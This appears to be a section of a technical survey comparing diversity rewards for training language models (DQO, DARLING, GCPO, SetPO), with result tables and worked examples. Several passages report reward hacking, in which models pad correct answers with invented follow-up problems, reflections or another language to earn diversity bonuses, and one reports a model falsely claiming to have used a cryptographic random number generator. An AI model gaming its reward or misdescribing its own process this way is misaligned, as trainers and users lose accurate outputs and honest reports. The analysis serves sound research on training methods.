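For proofs, one can describe the relevant difference to a language model and ask it to sort the responses. Poly-EPO (Orney et al.) does this with a judge that clusters responses by reasoning strategy. In principle, the judge can separate two proofs that are worded similarly but use different strategies, and group two paraphrases of the same proof.

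A judge takes more compute than an encoder. Poly-EPO's judge has 4 billion parameters, about 180 times as many as all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and processes all eight responses in full. A judge the same size as the policy does roughly as much arithmetic to process a response as the policy did to generate it, although it can process all the tokens in parallel. GCPO's encoder and Shapley credits together made training steps only about 1% longer.

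A judge can also reward superficial differences if its instructions are vague. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini only to rate the diversity of two models' responses. GPT-4o-mini gave DQO's short stories 0.8 out of 1 for their varied character names and professions, while noting that the stories shared a structure in which retired people reflect on their past. On Dolly, it credited DQO for varied formatting.

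*Breaking Winner-Takes-All* gave GPT-5.4 more specific instructions, asking it to rate differences in logic, formulas and overall approach across 32 solutions. On AIME 2025, the average rating was 1.96 out of 10 for GRPO and 2.58 for GCPO. This suggests that a reward based on embeddings can increase variety in reasoning, though GPT-5.4 still rated the solutions as quite similar. The paper doesn't compare these ratings with human ones.

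A trained classifier could be an alternative that needs less compute. People would label pairs of responses as using the same strategy or different ones, and a small model would learn to predict the labels. It would capture only the distinctions that the labels cover, so a classifier trained on algebra might fail on geometry. A group of eight responses has 28 pairs, which a small model could still compare quickly.

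The scores in the earlier sections can be computed directly from a judge's clusters. Two responses have a similarity of 1 if they are in the same cluster and 0 otherwise, which makes the Vendi score the effective number of strategies. Pairwise labels from a classifier can contradict one another and fail to form a valid similarity matrix, so the responses must first be sorted into consistent clusters.

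Clustering also makes the reward change more abruptly. If a judge moves one of four responses from a shared cluster to a new one, the number of strategies rises by one, even if the response was borderline. A small error in an embedding usually changes an embedding-based score only slightly.

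## Combining diversity with quality, and how models exploit the bonus

A diversity score doesn't distinguish a new proof from nonsense, since both may lie far from the other responses in the group. Training methods therefore combine diversity with a measure of quality. DQO and SetPO add a weighted diversity bonus to the quality reward, DARLING multiplies quality by diversity, and GCPO divides a fixed reward among only the correct responses.

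*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DARLING, which measures diversity with a trained classifier instead of embedding distances. The classifier decides whether two responses are equivalent, and a response's diversity is the share of the other responses in its group that are not equivalent to it. The response's reward is its quality score multiplied by that share.

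### One group under each rule

Suppose a group has four responses. Two are copies of one correct solution, the third is an unrelated correct solution, and the fourth is wrong and unrelated to the others. The table shows each response's reward when a verifier scores quality, with the reward minus the group mean in brackets. DQO has a diversity weight of 1.

| Rule | Each correct copy | Different correct solution | Unusual wrong answer |
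|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier reward only | 1 (0.25) | 1 (0.25) | 0 (−0.75) |
| Added bonus, DQO | 1.41 (0.11) | 1.69 (0.39) | 0.69 (−0.61) |
| Multiplied, DARLING | 0.67 (0.08) | 1 (0.42) | 0 (−0.58) |
| Correct responses only, GCPO | 0.92 (0.17) | 1.16 (0.41) | 0 (−0.75) |

Before the mean is subtracted, DQO gives the wrong answer a much higher reward than DARLING does. Afterwards, the two rules give almost identical results for this group, because DARLING lowers the rewards of the correct copies, which brings the mean closer to zero. Only GCPO keeps the full penalty for the wrong answer.

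The rules differ more when the diversity weight is high. Under DQO, the unusual wrong answer in this group earns more than a correct copy once the weight exceeds about 3.5. Under DARLING and GCPO, a wrong answer can never earn more than a correct one.

SetPO adds its credit to the advantage after computing it, with a weight of 0.05 in its main GRPO runs. This lowers the advantage of the correct copies from 0.577 to 0.570, and raises that of the different correct solution from 0.577 to 0.584 and that of the wrong answer from −1.732 to −1.726. Chenyi Li and colleagues used a weight of 0.1 for their 32-billion-parameter model and 0.5 for the Countdown task.

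If every response in a group is wrong, DARLING and GCPO give them all a reward of zero, and the policy learns nothing from the group. DQO and SetPO still favour the unusual ones.

Multiplying quality by diversity causes another problem when quality comes from a reward model. Such models learn from comparisons between responses, so only differences between their scores are meaningful, and the zero point is arbitrary. If two poor responses both score −2, one with a diversity of 1 gets −2 and one with a diversity of 2/3 gets −1.33, so the rule favours the more repetitive one. Adding a constant to all the scores would change DARLING's incentives but not DQO's.

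### Unrelated text after a correct answer

When Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues first tried DQO on GSM8K with a verifier reward, the model earned the diversity bonus by writing more text after the correct answer, not by solving problems differently.

In one example, the model was asked how many coins Gretchen has in total if she has 70 gold coins, 30 more than her silver coins. It correctly answered 110, then introduced a multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of 5 and began to solve it.

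This works because the verifier checks only the final answer, so text added after a correct answer cannot lower the verifier reward. But the encoder computes one vector for the whole response, so the added text moves the embedding away from those of the other responses. The GSM8K runs limited responses to 256 tokens, about the encoder's default input limit, so the embedding included the added text.

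Suppose all four responses contain the same solution, and each then adds an equally long passage on a different subject. If the average vectors of the solution and the four passages are equally long and at right angles to one another, the similarity of every pair of responses falls from 1 to 1/2. The log-determinant score rises from 1.61 to 2.47, so the policy gets 74% of the increase that four entirely unrelated responses would bring, with a single solution.

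Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues tried to prevent this by multiplying the diversity term by the cosine similarity between the response and the prompt, expecting irrelevant text to earn little. Instead, the model learned to add text that resembled the prompt. For example, when asked how many hours Bobby spends on lunches and breaks in five days, it correctly answered 5. It then made up a problem about walking Bobby's dog after meals and answered that with 14.

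A second word problem about Bobby resembles the prompt in names, subject and style, so it passes a relevance test based on similarity to the prompt. It also differs from whatever the other responses add. The test measures whether text is on topic, but the added text was at fault because nobody had asked for it.

The dog example also shows a weakness in the check. The prompt requires the final answer to follow a marker, and the response contains two marked answers, 5 and 14. The response counted as correct, so the verifier must have used the first. A verifier that used the last one would have rejected the response, but the model could still add text that contains no marked answer.

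Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues solved the problem in their runs by replacing the verifier with a reward model, which scores the whole response and so gives a lower score to a correct solution followed by irrelevant text. They acknowledge that this limits DQO, since training for reasoning usually relies on verifiers. A reward model assesses more of the response than a verifier does, but it is less reliable at judging whether the answer is correct.

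### GCPO's fixed budget

*Breaking Winner-Takes-All* argues that additive bonuses encourage this exploitation because they add reward that doesn't depend on correctness. GCPO sets the total reward equal to the number of correct responses and divides it among them according to their Shapley credits.

The average reward therefore depends only on accuracy, whereas an additive bonus would let a policy raise its average by becoming more varied, even if it also became less accurate.

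Two of the paper's ablations on AIME 2025 test this design.

| Version | Pass@1 | Average over 16 attempts | Pass@16 | Rated diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 33.33 | 35.21 | 58.13 | 1.96 |
| GCPO without coupling to correctness | 43.60 | 39.95 | 60.73 | 2.47 |
| Additive bonus instead of redistribution | 48.17 | 44.27 | 64.79 | 2.33 |
| Full GCPO | 49.02 | 45.46 | 66.47 | 2.58 |

Of the ablations, removing the link between diversity and correctness lowered accuracy the most. Pass@1 fell by 5.4 points, and the average over 16 attempts fell by 5.5, or about 26 of 480 answers. Rated diversity hardly changed, so less of the variety was useful. The size of the effect is uncertain because there was one training run and 30 problems, but the result agrees with the theory.

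The evidence for the fixed budget is much weaker. Replacing it with an additive bonus lowered pass@1 by only 0.85 points, about a quarter of one problem, and the average by 1.2 points, about six answers. This version kept nearly nine tenths of GCPO's lead over GRPO on that average. On this test, making diversity depend on correctness seems to matter, but not much whether the method adds reward or redistributes it.

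### Can a correct response still be padded?

Requiring correctness prevents the model from earning a bonus for unusual wrong answers. It doesn't directly address padding, because a padded solution is still correct and its embedding is still different.

In an experiment with DARLING, Tianjian Li and colleagues replaced the classifier with a simpler measure, the share of a response's four-word sequences that appear in no other response of its group. They multiplied this by the verifier reward, so wrong answers earned nothing. The model still exploited the diversity measure. After giving its final answer to a geometry problem, it added reflections on which parts had been difficult, what it had learned and how hard the problem was. In other cases it switched to another language.

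Across four competition benchmarks, this version averaged 22.5% on pass@1, compared with 23.4% for GRPO without a diversity reward, and 54.5% on pass@128, compared with 53.4%. The reward therefore led the model to write a large amount of new text but hardly increased the number of problems it solved.

In principle, a model could exploit GCPO with the same strategy. Suppose all four responses in a group contain the same correct solution, and one of them adds an equal amount of unrelated text. The padded response's similarity to the others falls to 0.71. The table shows how much higher its reward (or, for SetPO, its advantage) is than that of each unpadded copy.

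| Method | Lead of the padded response |
|---|---|
| DQO, weight 1 | 0.22 |
| SetPO, weight 0.05 | 0.005 |
| GCPO | 0.27 |
| DARLING, if the classifier ignores the padding | 0 |
| DARLING, if the classifier sees a new solution | 0.67 |

GCPO rewards the padding slightly more than DQO does. The fixed budget doesn't prevent this, because GRPO subtracts the group mean, so a response becomes more likely if its reward is above that mean, whether or not the total has grown.

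Under the budget, padding raises a response's reward whatever the other responses do. If only one response is padded, it earns 1.20 and the other three earn 0.93 each. If all four add different text, each earns 1 again, but a response that then leaves out the padding earns only 0.92.

These figures assume that the encoder reads the whole response. If the GCPO runs kept the encoder's default limit of 256 tokens, text added after the answer in a long solution had no effect on the reward. The model could still raise its reward by varying the opening, for example by restating the problem in different ways. This would be harder to notice than a paragraph about a dog.

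GCPO's higher accuracy doesn't rule out padding, because adding text after a correct answer leaves accuracy unchanged. A better test would measure how much text follows the final answer during training and compare it with a run trained on the verifier reward alone. Computing the embedding only from the text up to the first final answer would remove the incentive to add text afterwards, but not the incentive to pad the solution itself.

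SetPO's small weight on the diversity bonus reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because when every response in the group is correct, even a lead of 0.005 in reward favours the padded response. The main SetPO runs also limited responses to 756 tokens, which left less room for padding.

### DARLING with a semantic classifier

DARLING uses its classifier to guard against padding. For conversations and creative writing, Tianjian Li and colleagues trained a small language model on about 1,000 pairs of responses that people had labelled equivalent or different. It agreed with human labels on 78% of 100 new pairs. For mathematics, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on pairs of solutions labelled by a larger language model according to whether they used different strategies. It matched the larger model's labels on 89% of 200 new pairs.

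The labeling instructions for mathematics covered solution methods, key reasoning steps and underlying concepts. A classifier that has learned these criteria should treat a solution and its padded copy as equivalent. But the instructions also counted two solutions with the same approach as different if important intermediate steps differed, so variations on one strategy could still earn a bonus.

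The first set of runs used 10,000 prompts from real conversations, eight responses per prompt, and a reward model to score quality. The next table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The win rate is the percentage of AlpacaEval prompts on which GPT-4o preferred the model's response to a reference response, adjusted for length. The last column is the number of different answers on NoveltyBench.

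| Reward | Divided by standard deviation | Win rate | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 31.9 | 5.28 |
| Quality only | Yes | 48.7 | 2.08 |
| Quality only | No | 52.6 | 2.28 |
| Quality × diversity | Yes | 51.6 | 3.35 |
| Quality × diversity | No (DARLING) | 55.2 | 5.49 |

DARLING's published win rate is 6.4 points higher than GRPO's, but 3.8 of those points come from not dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does. When both methods divide or neither does, multiplying the reward by diversity raised the win rate by 2.6 or 2.9 points, depending on which. It increased variety far more, especially without the division, where it restored the number of different answers to its level before training.

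A 70-billion-parameter model gave similar results. Its win rate was 80.4% with DARLING and 73.3% with GRPO, and its number of different answers was 4.26 with DARLING and 2.31 with GRPO. However, the benchmark's classifier and the one used in training learned from the same human labels, so DARLING may have benefited from errors they share.

Some of the published examples also look like mild padding. One user asks for a single shop that sells leather wallets and says that no reasoning is needed. The original 70-billion-parameter model replied "Amazon" all four times. After training with DARLING, the model suggested three different brands across four responses, but each response included several lines about leather, design or photographs.

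When asked to pick a number, the trained model chose 53 twice and two other numbers once each. Three of its four responses falsely claimed that it had used a cryptographic random number generator. Tianjian Li and colleagues count varied explanations of the same answer as a benefit. The examples don't include a model trained on quality alone, so the reward model, rather than the diversity bonus, may be responsible for the extra text.

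The DARLING paper also compares multiplying quality and diversity with adding them, after rescaling both signals to the same mean and spread. Adding them gave a win rate of 53.2% and 5.23 different answers, close to the 55.2% and 5.49 that DARLING got by multiplying them. On creative writing prompts from another benchmark, the two methods were almost equal. The advantage of multiplication is mainly practical, since it doesn't require a weight for diversity.

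The mathematics runs used a verifier reward and 10,000 problems. The table averages four competition benchmarks, with 256 attempts at each problem.

| Model | Training | Pass@1 | Pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | GRPO | 23.4 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | DARLING | 26.9 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | GRPO | 32.2 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | DARLING | 36.1 | 70.2 |

The larger model's pass@1 gain is 3.9 points when calculated from the individual benchmarks, although the paper's text gives 1.9. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation made almost no difference to GRPO here, so it can't explain these gains.

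On AIME 2025, the smaller model's pass@1 was nearly the same with both methods (19.5% and 20.1%), while its pass@128 rose from 53.3% to 62.3%. The extra variety therefore helped when the model had many attempts, without lowering its accuracy on a single attempt. The reward for unique word sequences also multiplied diversity by correctness, but only the reward for varied solution strategies improved accuracy.

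### Raising the diversity weight

An additive method needs a weight to balance diversity against quality. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues varied DQO's weight on two tasks, Dolly and GSM8K, with four responses per prompt and a reward model for quality. The table includes most of their settings, with quality measured by the reward model's score on Dolly and the percentage of problems solved on GSM8K.

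| Task | Diversity weight | Distinct-4 | Quality, one response | Quality, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 0 (PPO) | 0.64 | 5.65 | 8.39 |
| Dolly | 0.5 | 0.69 | 5.84 | 8.79 |
| Dolly | 1 | 0.69 | 5.92 | 8.73 |
| Dolly | 1.5 | 0.79 | 5.47 | 8.56 |
| Dolly | 2 | 0.82 | 5.42 | 8.69 |
| GSM8K | 0 (GRPO) | 0.32 | 76.8 | 87.9 |
| GSM8K | 0.5 | 0.33 | 74.6 | 89.2 |
| GSM8K | 1 | 0.42 | 76.3 | 91.2 |
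| GSM8K | 2 | 0.54 | 76.7 | 92.7 |
| GSM8K | 5 | 0.62 | 77.7 | 93.3 |

On Dolly, weights up to 1 improved both variety and quality. At 1.5 and 2, a single response scored slightly lower than one from the model trained on reward alone, but the best of ten still scored higher.

The size of that loss is uncertain, because raising the weight from 1 to 2 lowers the single-response score by 0.50 in this table but by 0.15 in the kernel tests.

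On GSM8K, pass@10 rose steadily with the weight and was 5.4 points above GRPO's at a weight of 5. Pass@1 showed no lasting cost.

One likely reason for the difference is how each task measures quality. A solution to a word problem can use unusual wording and still reach the right number, whereas Dolly's reward model scores the wording itself. The range of safe weights also depends on the ridge, since a weight of 1 ruined quality on Dolly when the ridge was 0.1.

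More varied text doesn't always raise pass@k. The competing method GRPO-likelihood, which favours responses to which the policy assigns low probability, had a distinct-4 score of 0.86 on GSM8K, more than twice DQO's score at a weight of 1. But its pass@10 was 80.4%, 7.5 points below ordinary GRPO's.

DARLING may also reduce performance on tasks where few answers are good. On the difficult mathematics and programming prompts of ArenaHard, its win rate was 31.1%, compared with 33.9% for GRPO and 32.7% for the additive version. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the decline may be due to chance. On the creative prompts of the same benchmark, DARLING's win rate was 68.8%, compared with 61.1% for GRPO.
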